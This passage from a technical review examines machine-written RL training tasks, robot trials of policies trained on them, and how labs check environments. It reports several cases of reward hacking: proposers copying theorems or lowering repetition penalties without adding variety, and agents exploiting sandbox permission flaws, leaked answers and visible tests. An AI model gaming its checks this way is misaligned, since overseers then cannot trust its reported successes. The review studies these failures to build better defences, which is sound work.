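| Trained on one predictor | 20.0% | 90.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained on the lower score of two predictors | 17.3% | 83.5% | 68.5% |

The share of useful tasks doubled, partly because fewer tasks were invalid. Among valid tasks, the useful share rose from about 15% to 22%. A generator trained on real solver results for the same 30 steps did worse, reaching 14.0%, and used more than twice as many solver attempts.

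The tasks became less varied as a result, with nearly three quarters of them about sorting order. This is an observed case of what Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, though here the generator was exploiting a fixed predictor rather than a learning solver. The effect varied, and with mathematics problems for a larger solver, the most common topic's share fell from 60.5% to 51.6%.

Using two predictors and rewarding the lower score helped a little, because a task then had to satisfy both. In a small further experiment, Wolf and colleagues collected tasks that the predictor had wrongly scored as useful and trained a second predictor on them. This kept most of the gain, and the tasks no longer concentrated on one topic. They also varied the penalty for moving away from the original generator. A weaker penalty produced more useful but less varied tasks, and at the weakest setting the mathematics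 run collapsed completely. This supports Wei and colleagues' second remedy but shows that it also limits the benefits of training.

A deeper problem is that "useful" is still defined only by the solve rate. A task with a fixed 25% chance of success would be solved one to three times in eight attempts 79% of the time, so it would usually count as useful. Wolf and colleagues did not train the solver on the generated tasks, so their results do not show how much it would have learned from them.

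### Rewarding the effect on the solver

CompassPlay tries to reward what a task would teach. For each task it computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the solver's parameters would affect its error on a verified solution. It computes another gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the desired abilities. If g is the gradient for the task and h the one for the reference problems, the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

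r = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖).

If the value is near 1, a small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems, while a value near 0 means the step should have little effect on them. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents the proposer from earning more reward just by writing tasks with large gradients. The guessing task would pass the basic condition, since some attempts succeed and some fail, but its gradient should have little in common with that of real problems.

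In the coding experiment, the proposer wrote programming tasks, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that it never saw. Over three runs, the new method averaged 58.4% accuracy on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the usual reward. The gain in mathematics is less certain, because the new method's runs varied by almost 3 points and its reference problems gave it information about mathematics that the usual reward lacked. Computing gradients also increased the compute needed for training by about a third. When each method had 69 GPU-hours, the new method led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

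Measuring the solver's improvement directly takes even more compute. SOAR trains copies of the solver on groups of tasks and rewards the proposer for how much the copies improve on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of gradient comparison took less. SOAR's coding accuracy was also lower, but the comparison rests on one run.

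The second experiment produced the clearest observed case of a proposer gaming its reward. The tasks were theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The reference gradient came from the proof of the given theorem, so the easiest way to match it was to submit the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% were the original theorem with only the names changed, compared with 0.3% under the usual reward.

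The fix was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, equal to 1 minus the share of words and symbols the two theorems have in common. Exact copies then fell to 1.0% at the audit. The next table compares the variants at iteration 115. Its last column shows how many more theorems were solved with each variant than with the usual reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Proposer reward | Close copies | Extra theorems solved |
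|---|---|---|
| Gradient match | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Gradient match × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone stopped the copying but did worse than the usual reward, which suggests that being different does not make a theorem useful. These differences are small compared with the total of about 2,000 theorems the solver proved, and each variant ran only once. With the combined reward, the solver reached the usual reward's final total using 40% less computation, but after 150 iterations it was only 21 theorems ahead.

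### Gamed novelty scores

CompassPlay's novelty factor compares wording, so a proposer could in theory satisfy it by rewriting a theorem more thoroughly. Something close to this happened in R-Zero, a 2025 system for reasoning problems. R-Zero has no program to compute correct answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. According to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, if s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is

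r = min(s, 1 − s) − (size of the question's cluster) / (size of the batch).

The first part of the reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts agree. A question about the result of a coin toss would score well at first. But the solver trains on the majority answer, so it can learn to say "heads" every time. The reward then disappears, even though the solver has learned nothing true.

The second part penalises repetition. R-Zero groups questions that share sequences of words, and questions in larger groups lose more reward. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the same penalty. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to an old kind of question in a later round. It also compares only wording, so a problem about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations.

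Li and colleagues tracked R-Zero during training and found that the repetition penalty fell steadily while actual repetition rose, both within and between rounds. The proposer had learned to reduce the penalty without making its tasks more varied. The solver's scores levelled off or declined after about three rounds.

R-Diverse stores questions from all earlier rounds. To compare two questions, it has a model write a program that solves each one, with the names of objects removed, and compares the programs. With Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6% before training to 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, while R-Zero reached 49.1%. The system also mixes old questions into the solver's training, so the better novelty measure may not account for the whole difference. A proposer could eventually game this measure too, for instance by writing problems that need the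 same reasoning but lead to differently structured programs. Something similar happened with a solver in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained for varied solutions learned to fool the judge that counted them.

Bonuses of this kind don't always lead to gaming. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) rewarded a proposer for tasks with a solve rate near 50% and added bonuses for the number of subtasks and the variety of actions. The proposer could have collected these bonuses by padding its tasks with irrelevant steps. In AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, they traced which actions contributed to the final result. With subtasks, the proposer made fewer calls to the apps on average, and a larger share of those calls contributed to the result. The average number of subtasks still rose from about 0.8 to 2.3.

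The system's design may explain this. The proposer has to carry out its own task before submitting it, so every additional subtask takes work, and a filter removes duplicates. Saving the state after each subtask also gives the solver's checker something definite to compare. The trained 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.7% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 47.3% for an adapted version of R-Zero.

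### Task writers without a trained reward

The generators in OMNI-EPIC, Eurekaverse and Dreaming in Code have fixed weights, so they cannot learn to exploit a reward. The systems still put selection pressure on tasks by choosing which ones to keep, practise or develop further. Suppose 2% of a generator's tasks are guessing games with a 25% chance of success, and a filter keeps tasks that the solver completes one to three times in eight attempts. It would keep 79% of the guessing games. If it kept 10% of the other tasks, guessing games would make up about 14% of the final set.

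With a simple filter, the effect doesn't build up, since the next batch would again contain 2% guessing games. It can build up if the system uses the tasks it keeps as examples for new ones, as Dreaming in Code does when it chooses parent levels by learnability. Removing the guessing games from the archive would reverse the buildup, but a trained proposer would keep writing them until further training changed its weights.

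## Robot trials of policies trained on machine-written tasks

A physical robot is a stronger test of generated tasks than a simulator, because the language model didn't create the room or the laws of physics. A policy that has learned only to satisfy a faulty simulation will fail visibly on the real robot, for example by missing the plate when it tries to place a box on it.

The result of a robot trial depends on much more than the task set. The real camera picks up glare and shadows that the simulator did not render. The real floor may have more friction than the simulated one, and the motors may respond late. If researchers fine-tuned the policy on real demonstrations, the robot may have learned the task mainly from those.

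A robot trial also does not test each generated task. Researchers choose a few tasks to set up in the laboratory and arrange the objects themselves, so they can leave out a task with a false description, such as GenSim's pyramid. The trial measures how useful the task set was for training, and a set with some faulty tasks can still be useful.

### GenSim's trial

For *GenSim*, the researchers used an XArm-7 robot arm with a suction gripper and an overhead camera. They pretrained policies on different sets of simulated tasks, then fine-tuned them on 205 real demonstrations, 10 to 25 for each of 12 test tasks. Each policy made ten attempts at every task:

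| Simulated pretraining | Fine-tuning on real data | Successes in 120 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 | 0% |
| None | Yes | 33 | 27.5% |
| Human-written tasks | Yes | 47 | 39.2% |
| 50 tasks generated by GPT-4 | Yes | 56 | 46.7% |
| 70 tasks generated by GPT-4 | Yes | 75 | 62.5% |

The paper reports an improvement over the baselines of 25% in its abstract and "over 20%" in its main text. The counts work out to an improvement of 23.3 percentage points over pretraining on human-written tasks.

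The policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks beat the one pretrained on human-written tasks in 10 of the 12 tests and tied in the other two, so luck in individual attempts probably doesn't explain its advantage. The evidence for the 50-task set is weaker, because the policy pretrained on it had only nine more successes than the one pretrained on human-written tasks and did worse on four of the tests. Adding 20 more generated tasks led to another 19 successes, perhaps because those tasks were especially relevant or because one training run went better than another.

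The benefit was also uneven. Two tests, sorting garbage and placing bread, used objects unlike those in the simulation. In these, the 70-task policy succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 for the policy without pretraining. In the other ten tests, the 70-task policy succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts and the other policy in 28.

### What ten attempts can show

Results for single tasks are much less certain than the totals. The 70-task policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at packing spheres, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of 40% to 89% for its true success rate. The other fine-tuned policies succeeded 4, 6 and 7 times, so this test is too small to rank the four policies. Even 21 successes in 30 attempts would leave an interval of 52% to 83%.

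*GenSim* singles out building a wheel as a task on which pretraining made the robot more robust. The 70-task policy succeeded 3 times in 10 and the others never did, but that difference could easily be chance. If one policy fails all ten attempts, another must succeed at least five times in ten for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

### Eurekaverse on a four-legged robot

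In GenSim's trial, the sets of tasks differed in size as well as in who wrote them, and all the successful policies had also learned from real demonstrations. Liang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the tasks. They compared a policy trained on Eurekaverse's generated obstacle courses with one trained on human-designed courses. Both policies had the same reward function and training set-up, and both trained entirely in simulation.

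They also prepared both policies for the hardware in the same way. In simulation, a teacher policy first learned with exact terrain heights, and a student policy then learned to imitate it from simulated depth-camera images. The researchers varied friction, mass and motor strength, delayed the robot's actions by 0.02 seconds, and added noise and missing pixels to the images.

The researchers then tested the Unitree Go1 on boxes, gaps, ramps and stairs. For the first three, each policy had ten trials at each difficulty, starting from five different distances. On the stairs, each policy had ten trials in total, and the researchers counted the steps the robot climbed.

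The Eurekaverse policy generally did better on all four obstacles. With it, the robot, which is 64.5 cm long and 40 cm tall, jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. It also walked up a 30-degree ramp and climbed the whole staircase. These results are for the hardest obstacles the robot cleared, so they don't measure how reliably it cleared them.

The policy trained on human-designed courses often triggered the motors' power protection. It damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers cancelled its remaining trials. We don't know how many of those it would have completed, but excluding them would favour this policy because its behaviour made further testing unsafe.

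The two policies shared a reward function, so the difference in safety probably came from the courses, though it could also reflect variation between training runs. But the human-designed courses came from an earlier study that used a different robot, the A1, which weighs the same as the Go1 but has motors about 40% stronger. Eurekaverse fitted its courses to the Go1, which may explain some of its advantage.

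After training the policy, Liang and colleagues built four mixed courses with features such as a bouncy yoga ball, thrown objects and a gap that widened as the robot reached it. The policy got through all four, which shows versatility but does not give a success rate.

### Physics ranges chosen by GPT-4

How a policy is prepared for the hardware can determine whether it works at all. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 did part of this preparation for a task that people had set, which was to make a Go1 robot walk forward at 2 metres per second.

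GPT-4 was first told to consider safety and write a reward function, which the system used to train a policy. The system then changed one physical property of the simulation at a time to find the range in which this policy still worked. Given these ranges, GPT-4 chose which properties to vary in further training and by how much. For example, it kept bounciness to the lower half of its range because walking involves little bouncing.

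The researchers trained policies with 16 of GPT-4's choices and tested them all on a five-metre track. They also tried other combinations:

| Reward function | Physics ranges | Average speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Chosen by people | 1.32 m/s |
| Written by GPT-4 | Chosen by people | 1.35 m/s |
| Written by GPT-4 | No variation | 1.21 m/s |
| Written by GPT-4 | Chosen by GPT-4 within tested limits | 1.66 m/s |
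| Written by GPT-4 | Chosen by GPT-4 without tested limits | 0.09 m/s |

GPT-4's reward function made almost no difference when people chose the physics ranges. Letting GPT-4 choose the ranges seems to have helped, although speeds varied a lot between runs. The clearest result is in the last row, which used the same task and reward function as the row above. There, 15 of the 16 policies were so jerky and dangerous that the researchers counted their speed as zero. Badly chosen physics could therefore make even excellent generated tasks look worthless in a trial.

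Ma and colleagues also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball. It stayed up for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory and 10.7 seconds in simulation. The simulator could not model a soft ball faithfully, so the longer time in the laboratory does not mean that the simulation was accurate. The simulated tests included a wide range of disturbances, and in the laboratory a person held a strap to support the robot if it fell.

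### RoboTwin 2.0 and AnyTask

GenSim's policies failed completely without real data from the test tasks. Two systems from 2025 trained robot arms that could do without it.

In *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people described 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs to demonstrate them. The system revised the programs using the results of simulated runs. These programs never succeeded on 18 of the tasks, but the published demonstrations cover all 50, so people probably wrote some of the programs used to produce them.

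Chen and colleagues used four tasks in the robot trial: stacking bowls, passing a block between hands, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell. They started from RDT, a policy other researchers had pretrained on recordings from many robots, and trained it further on 10 real demonstrations from tidy tables, on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, or on both. The table shows average success rates.

| Test conditions | 10 real | 10 real and 1,000 simulated | 1,000 simulated |
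|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background, tidy | 29.5% | 43.0% | not tested |
| Familiar background, cluttered | 14.0% | 41.5% | not tested |
| New background, tidy | 15.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| New background, cluttered | 9.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The 367% relative improvement reported in the abstract comes from the last row alone. Across all four rows, adding simulated data raised the average success rate from 17.0% to 41.4%, a relative improvement of about 143%. The individual rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 attempts at each task in each condition.

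The simulated demonstrations varied in lighting, background, clutter and table height. This variation may explain much of the gain, which was larger on cluttered tables. An experiment in simulation by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave RDT extra pretraining on 9,600 demonstrations of 32 tasks and tested it in varied scenes. Its average success rate was 18.8% without the extra pretraining, 14.6% with demonstrations in plain scenes, and 24.8% with the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks in varied scenes. The choice of tasks cannot explain the difference between the last two figures.

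In AnyTask, the language model writes the tasks too. Gong and colleagues generated eight tasks for their robot trial, from lifting a banana to opening a drawer and putting a strawberry inside. They trained a separate policy for each task on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, using no real data. In 30 attempts per task, with the objects in random positions, the policies succeeded 44% of the time on average.

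The researchers still did some of the work of transferring the policies to the robot themselves. They scanned the real drawer, built its simulated model by hand, and gave the language model a ready-made skill for opening it. They also combined images from four depth cameras into a point cloud, removed the colours because these could differ between simulation and reality, and added artificial measurement errors during training.

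### How much credit the tasks deserve

The trials differ too much for their success rates to form a ranking:

| System and source | What the language model wrote | Robot test | Real data used | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim, *GenSim* | Tasks | 12 tasks, 10 attempts each | 205 demonstrations | 62.5% | 39.2% with human-written tasks |
| Eurekaverse, Liang and colleagues | Obstacle courses | 4 kinds of obstacle, mostly 10 trials per difficulty | None | Gaps of up to 75 cm | Generally worse with human-designed courses |
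| RoboTwin 2.0, Chen and colleagues | Programs for demonstrations | 4 tasks in 4 conditions | 10 demonstrations, and a policy pretrained on robot data | 41.4% | 17.0% without simulated data |
| AnyTask, Gong and colleagues | Tasks and programs for demonstrations | 8 tasks, 30 attempts each | None | 44% | None |

Only GenSim and Eurekaverse compared machine-written tasks with human-written ones on a robot. In GenSim's trial, policies trained on real demonstrations alone succeeded 27.5% of the time. Pretraining on 70 generated tasks raised the success rate by 35 points, while pretraining on human-written tasks raised it by 11.7. The 23.3-point difference can't all be credited to the language model's skill at writing tasks, because the human-written collection that GenSim started from had only 10 tasks, and human-written and generated tasks had brought similar improvements in simulation.

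The Eurekaverse comparison gives stronger evidence that generated tasks can be better for training, though neither policy would have worked without the researchers' simulator, reward function and preparation for the hardware. The RoboTwin 2.0 trial supports the use of simulated demonstrations but provides little evidence about machine-written tasks. AnyTask's 44% shows that a largely automated process can produce working robot policies, but the trial had no comparison policy to show whether human-written tasks would have done better or worse.

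A stronger trial would compare policies trained on equal numbers of human-written and generated tasks, with the same number of demonstrations, the same physics ranges and the same real data. The researchers would repeat the training several times, and the person judging the attempts would not know which policy was controlling the robot.

### Where the failures came from

Testing the same policy on the same task in simulation can help find the cause of a failure. If the policy fails there too, the problem probably lies in the task, the demonstrations or the training. Gong and colleagues tested other AnyTask policies in simulation, trained on half as many demonstrations per task as those in the robot trial. The policies trained on demonstrations from the same planning method as in the robot trial succeeded in 42.0% of attempts at lifting, 40.7% at picking and placing, and 2.0% at stacking.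 The tasks differed from those in the robot trial, but these rates suggest that many of the robot's failures were not caused by the move to the physical world.

Some of AnyTask's failures in simulation came from faulty rewards. In pick-and-place tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning sometimes earned reward by pushing objects instead of picking them up. This fault did not affect the robot trial, which used demonstrations from scripted plans.

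Using a model to judge the demonstrations can also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues tested the vision-language model that helps RoboTwin 2.0 revise its programs. It accepted 61 of 101 failed runs and rejected 13 of 29 successful ones. Its J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) was therefore about −0.05, no better than chance. The system also records success and failure directly from the simulator, which limits the effect of these errors.

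If a policy works in simulation but not on the robot, the simulation is the more likely cause. GenSim's policies fit this pattern, since they performed well on simulated tasks but scored zero on the robot without real data. After fine-tuning, the robot still sometimes picked objects imprecisely or chose the wrong colour. Imprecise picking suggests a problem with the camera or the gripper. The colour errors could come from the laboratory's lighting or from generated tasks whose instructions did not match their goals.

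Sometimes a policy fails on a real robot because of flaws in both the task and the simulation. Ma and colleagues tested a policy from Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model, given no safety instructions, writes reward functions for a simulation with fixed physics. The policy could not walk at all on the real robot. They explain that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors, which favours reward functions without safety terms. Either a penalty for excessive force or a simulator in which overworked motors fail might have prevented this.

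## Reports from laboratories and suppliers on who checks the environments

Companies that train commercial language models have no test for each machine-written task as direct as watching whether a robot misses a plate, so they rely on their own checks and those of the suppliers that sell them tasks. Several laboratories have described these checks in technical reports. Laboratories choose what to publish, so the reports can show that a company used a method or found a fault, but not how common either is across the industry.

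### DeepSeek's synthesised environments

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published counts in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which lists the tasks it used to train agents by reinforcement learning:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real tools | Machine-written |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real repositories | Existing material |
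| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real tools | Existing material |
| General | 4,417 | Machine-written | Machine-written |

Models wrote the instructions for about 64% of these DeepSeek tasks but the environments for only 5%. The 4,417 general tasks belong to 1,827 environments. To make an environment, an agent collects data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for using it. The agent then proposes an easy task with two Python functions, one that solves the task through the tools and one that checks the answer. It revises the functions until the solution passes, then makes the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

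In DeepSeek's published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with spending limits that depend on the hotel's price. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but checking one is easy. However, the instructions are ambiguous for a hotel that costs exactly 500 yuan, because they set one rule for hotels costing 200 to 500 yuan and a stricter one for 500 to 800. A checker that applies the stricter rule would reject a plan that follows the other. The reference solution would not reveal this if the agent wrote it using the same reading.

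On 50 randomly chosen general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. The tasks were therefore hard, although overly strict checkers would also lower these figures. Reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone improved scores on three outside benchmarks, including τ²-bench, while a model trained only on search and code did not improve on them. This is good evidence that the set as a whole was useful, but it does not show how many of the tasks were sound.

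*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more automated system. DeepSeek now trains the model to write tasks and rewards it for their difficulty and correctness. For coding tasks, one agent designs the task, another builds it, several attempt it, and a separate agent looks for errors and loopholes. A repair agent fixes these, and the task goes through the checks again. At the start, employees and partners supply records of real work and of the model's failures, but the paper describes no step at which a person approves a task. If a model also judges correctness for the reward, the task writer could learn to satisfy that judge, as models trained to propose tasks have done with other rewards.

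DeepSeek credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training, because it left the training algorithm unchanged. This does not show how much of the improvement came from better checking and how much from having more tasks. DeepSeek also found that agents exploited faults outside the tasks themselves, including a permissions flaw in a file-system driver and a package server that leaked answers. A sound checker gives little protection if the agent can get the answer from the surrounding system.

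### Beam's terminal tasks

The American company Reflection gives a fuller account of its checks in the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), which describes the company's first model with downloadable weights. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open collections, suppliers and its own generators, and cut them to nearly one million for the final training run.

Many of these tasks ask an agent to work through a computer's command line, or terminal. Reflection's generator for them has three stages:

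1. **Seed.** A model reads web pages and keeps those that could supply material for a terminal task. The generator can also draw seeds from Reflection's own lists of subjects and task properties.
2. **Description.** A model turns the seed into a request. Settings control the tone and the amount of detail, which helped to prevent repetition.
3. **Task.** A coding agent builds the complete task and has ten rounds to pass the quality checks. If it fails, the generator drops the task.

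In one published pair of task descriptions, the short version requires the agent to merge two branches of a code repository, keep the changes from both and leave the tests passing. The detailed version also requires the repository's own tests to cover both features, so a checker written for it would reject some correct answers to the short version.

The quality checks begin with programmed tests. A reference solution must earn the full reward in all five runs, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five. A model then makes more than 15 further checks, such as whether the checker tests what the instructions require. Next, a strong model attempts the task, and Reflection discards the task if the model never solves it. Another model examines the successful attempts for cheating and for problems such as missing tools.

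Reflection also built an agent to attack the checkers. It receives a catalogue of known reward hacks and tries to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it succeeds, Reflection removes the task from the pool. Reflection continued to remove tasks when new hacks appeared during training, so the agent does not find every hack.

Reflection used human experts mainly to test its automated checks. The experts looked for cases where a model's judgement did not match what the check was meant to measure, and Reflection then revised the check. People also directly reviewed some tasks and some recorded attempts. Reflection does not report how many of each they reviewed or how often people and models agreed.

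The reviews and trial runs revealed ambiguous descriptions, checkers that ran out of time and sandboxes with too little memory or computing power. Some tasks asked the agent to treat a program as a black box, even though it could open the program and work out how it operated. Early tasks also ran the checker in the same environment as the agent, which made cheating easier, so Reflection moved the checker to a separate one.

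Reflection both generated and bought terminal tasks. It labelled each task by type of request and plotted both sets on one chart. Such a chart can show whether one source lacks a type of request, but not which source has more faulty checkers or has tasks that train a model better. Reflection calls purchased tasks high-quality but expensive, and it found systematic flaws in batches from both sources.

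### What each admission step catches

Other developers use many of the same steps, usually in roughly this order:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Crashes and missing files | Working programs that set the wrong task |
| A reference solution passes | Broken checkers and many impossible tasks | Mistakes shared by the solution and the checker |
| Doing nothing fails | Tasks that are complete at the start, and checkers that accept everything | Checkers that accept the wrong action |
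| Repeated runs agree | Results that depend on timing, networks or chance | Rare failures, and checkers that are always wrong in the same way |
| The solve rate is in range | Tasks that are too easy or seem impossible | False successes, and sound tasks beyond the current model |
| An adversarial attempt fails | Loopholes that the attacker can find | Other loopholes, and correct work that the checker rejects |
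| A person reads a sample | Misread instructions and faults that models share | Rare faults, and faults that appear only when the task runs |

*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical software, writes the second and third steps as a pair of conditions:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1,

where R is the checker, E₀ the starting state and E* the state after a reference solution. A checker can meet both conditions and still test only a proxy, like the one in the kitchenware shop that read only the order's status. The UI-Mate pipeline therefore has a further stage that tests whether the checker captures the instruction.

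Five repeated runs can also miss an unreliable task. If a sound solution fails at random in 10% of runs, it has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

For software tasks, Reflection added a model to look for correct solutions that the checker rejects, which none of the first six steps does directly. The model writes a different solution consistent with the instructions and, where practical, runs it. A rejection suggests that the tests require something missing from the instructions. A second model lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to pass with incomplete work.

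### What suppliers check

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a purchased task at $200 to $2,000. A task in *D3-Gym* (2026), a machine-written collection based on scientific code, cost around $3 to generate, but a supplier's price may also cover expert labour, supervision and profit. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from the company Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation per task in training. At that rate, training on a faulty $200 task could waste computation worth twelve times the task's price.

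Suppliers recruit the task writers and check their work before delivery. One founder told Barber and Denain that controlling quality while growing was the main bottleneck, and another interviewee asked how a company could be sure its contractors were "not just using LLMs". Purchased tasks may therefore also be machine-written, which makes them harder to compare with generated tasks.

The laboratory decides how to use a task after buying it, and the supplier does not always find out. One founder, asked whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation, said the question would be hard to answer. A supplier in that position may never hear about a loophole that appears only after thousands of attempts. Reflection says it worked with its suppliers to improve their tasks, so some of this information does reach suppliers.

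### Who is responsible for a defect in a shared collection

Open collections divide the work among more people. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a common interface to 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks, including roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in terminal use. Some tasks come from real code changes and others from language models. A few of the collections are benchmarks.

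For several software collections, Prime Intellect tested whether the reference fix passed and whether doing nothing failed:

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego (real data) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

These rates reflect more than defects in individual tasks, because Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages from SWE-rebench V2 when too many of their software images were broken. The total of 365,000 includes about 28,000 tasks that the company's own filtering removed, because it uses unfiltered counts for some collections. Other collections have not yet gone through these tests. For the 14,600 terminal tasks in TMax, the reported check was that every sandbox started and set up correctly, which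 is only the first admission step.

Prime Intellect keeps each collection's original scoring method, so any mistakes in that method come from the collection's authors. Reusing a task can introduce other defects. R2E-Gym leaves its tests where an agent can read them, which did no harm in its authors' own system but would let an agent in training see what it has to pass. Prime Intellect hides the tests until scoring. It calls this a mitigation rather than a guarantee, because the agent and the checker still share a sandbox, and it has seen agents exploit such gaps in its own training runs.

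The company also acknowledges that its tests cannot find false negatives. A test taken from a real code change may require the exact error message that the original programmer wrote. The reference fix passes such a test by definition, so its passing doesn't reveal that the test would reject an equally good fix with a different message.

Anyone can check these decisions, because Prime Intellect publishes the tasks it removed. It has also released a generator, described in its *General Agent* (2026), that uses an agent to write new tasks for a growing collection. Prime Intellect says it trained its model INTELLECT-3 on many environments contributed by outsiders. A fault in one contributor's checker can therefore affect a model developed by other people.

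OpenEnv, another open project, standardises how a training program starts an episode, sends actions and receives results. Its maintainers explain in *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) that each environment's author still defines its behaviour and scoring. The project's tools can confirm that an environment follows this interface, but one that does can still give the wrong reward.

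One maintainer found an environment fault while training a model to paint with code. When the drawing software timed out or the scoring model was unavailable, the environment returned a reward of zero, as if the painting were bad. He changed the environment to return no score in these cases and left those attempts out of training. An environment's author can prevent this fault, but the person running the training may be the only one who sees it.

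### Whether models can replace human reviewers

People cannot read every task at this scale. Reading Beam's final pool at 15 minutes per task would take about 250,000 hours. The practical dispute is over how far a laboratory can trust models to read the tasks instead.

The best published evidence for using models as checkers comes from *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a collection of 97,659 scientific tasks. One model wrote the tasks from 7,110 code repositories, and a model from another company checked them. The checker sent faulty tasks back with suggestions for up to three rounds, and 49.4% of the tasks it first rejected later passed. Three researchers with PhD-level training then reviewed a random sample of 600 accepted tasks. All three approved 95.5% of them.

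If that sample is representative, about 4,400 tasks in the full collection would fail the same review (95% confidence interval roughly 3,000 to 6,300). The review did not cover rejected tasks, so it does not show how many good ones the model discarded. The result may also not apply to other kinds of work, because Zhang and colleagues got their reference answers by running adapted scientific programs, and a task such as writing a business report has no such answer.

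An agent wrote each of Beam's office tasks and revised it until it passed eight programmed checks and nine checks by a model of the same family. A model from a different family then voted three times on whether the task had any of five kinds of defect. Only about 42% of the approved tasks survived. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* does not compare these verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear whether the first family approved many faulty tasks, the second rejected many good ones, or both. A laboratory using only one of the families would not have noticed the disagreement.

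In their survey, Li and colleagues say that methods for evaluating correctness are well established compared with those for diversity, complexity and realism. The disagreement over Beam's tasks suggests that this view is too optimistic for work without a definite answer. Earlier audits also found that generated checkers often rejected correct solutions.

Other developers have responded by adding more checks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a loop in which a model compares the instructions, solution, environment and checker, repairs faults and rejects weak tests. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), agents built on different open models attempt each task. The developers combine a coded checker with two kinds of model judge. They warn that these results "do not by themselves establish task validity" and add five further quality gates.

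*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives people a smaller role. It deals with web-page design, where no single program can measure quality. Experts calibrate the automated process that admits environments, and the system quarantines an environment if the judge's reward drifts from a separate warning measure.

The evidence supports letting models check every task while people measure how often the models are wrong. It does not show how much human review is enough. To find out, a laboratory could train one model on tasks that only models had approved and another on the same number of tasks that people had also reviewed, then compare the two models on tests with trusted checkers.

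### What outsiders cannot see

Laboratories vary widely in how much detail they report. DeepSeek gave exact task counts for V3.2 but not for V4.1-Flash. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) refers to "thousands of environments" for office work and describes repeated refinement of their marking schemes. Outsiders cannot use a total or a list of checks to calculate how often the checkers accept wrong work.

Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the tasks it was trained on. Outside companies tested the finished Beam model before its release, and one test covered reward hacking. Such a test can show that a model cheats without identifying the training task that taught it to.

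NVIDIA has been more open. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments and 37 datasets for one stage of reinforcement learning, and the company has released most of the environments, so other people can run them and look for faults. Faults could also spread between companies. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote some of the terminal tasks used to produce training examples for NVIDIA's model, so any blind spots in DeepSeek's model could have affected those tasks.

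A laboratory could let outsiders estimate its error rates without publishing its whole collection of tasks. It would need to give them a random sample of both accepted and rejected tasks, with the checkers and some recorded attempts. The accepted tasks would show how many faulty tasks pass the filters, and the rejected tasks would show how many sound ones the filters remove.
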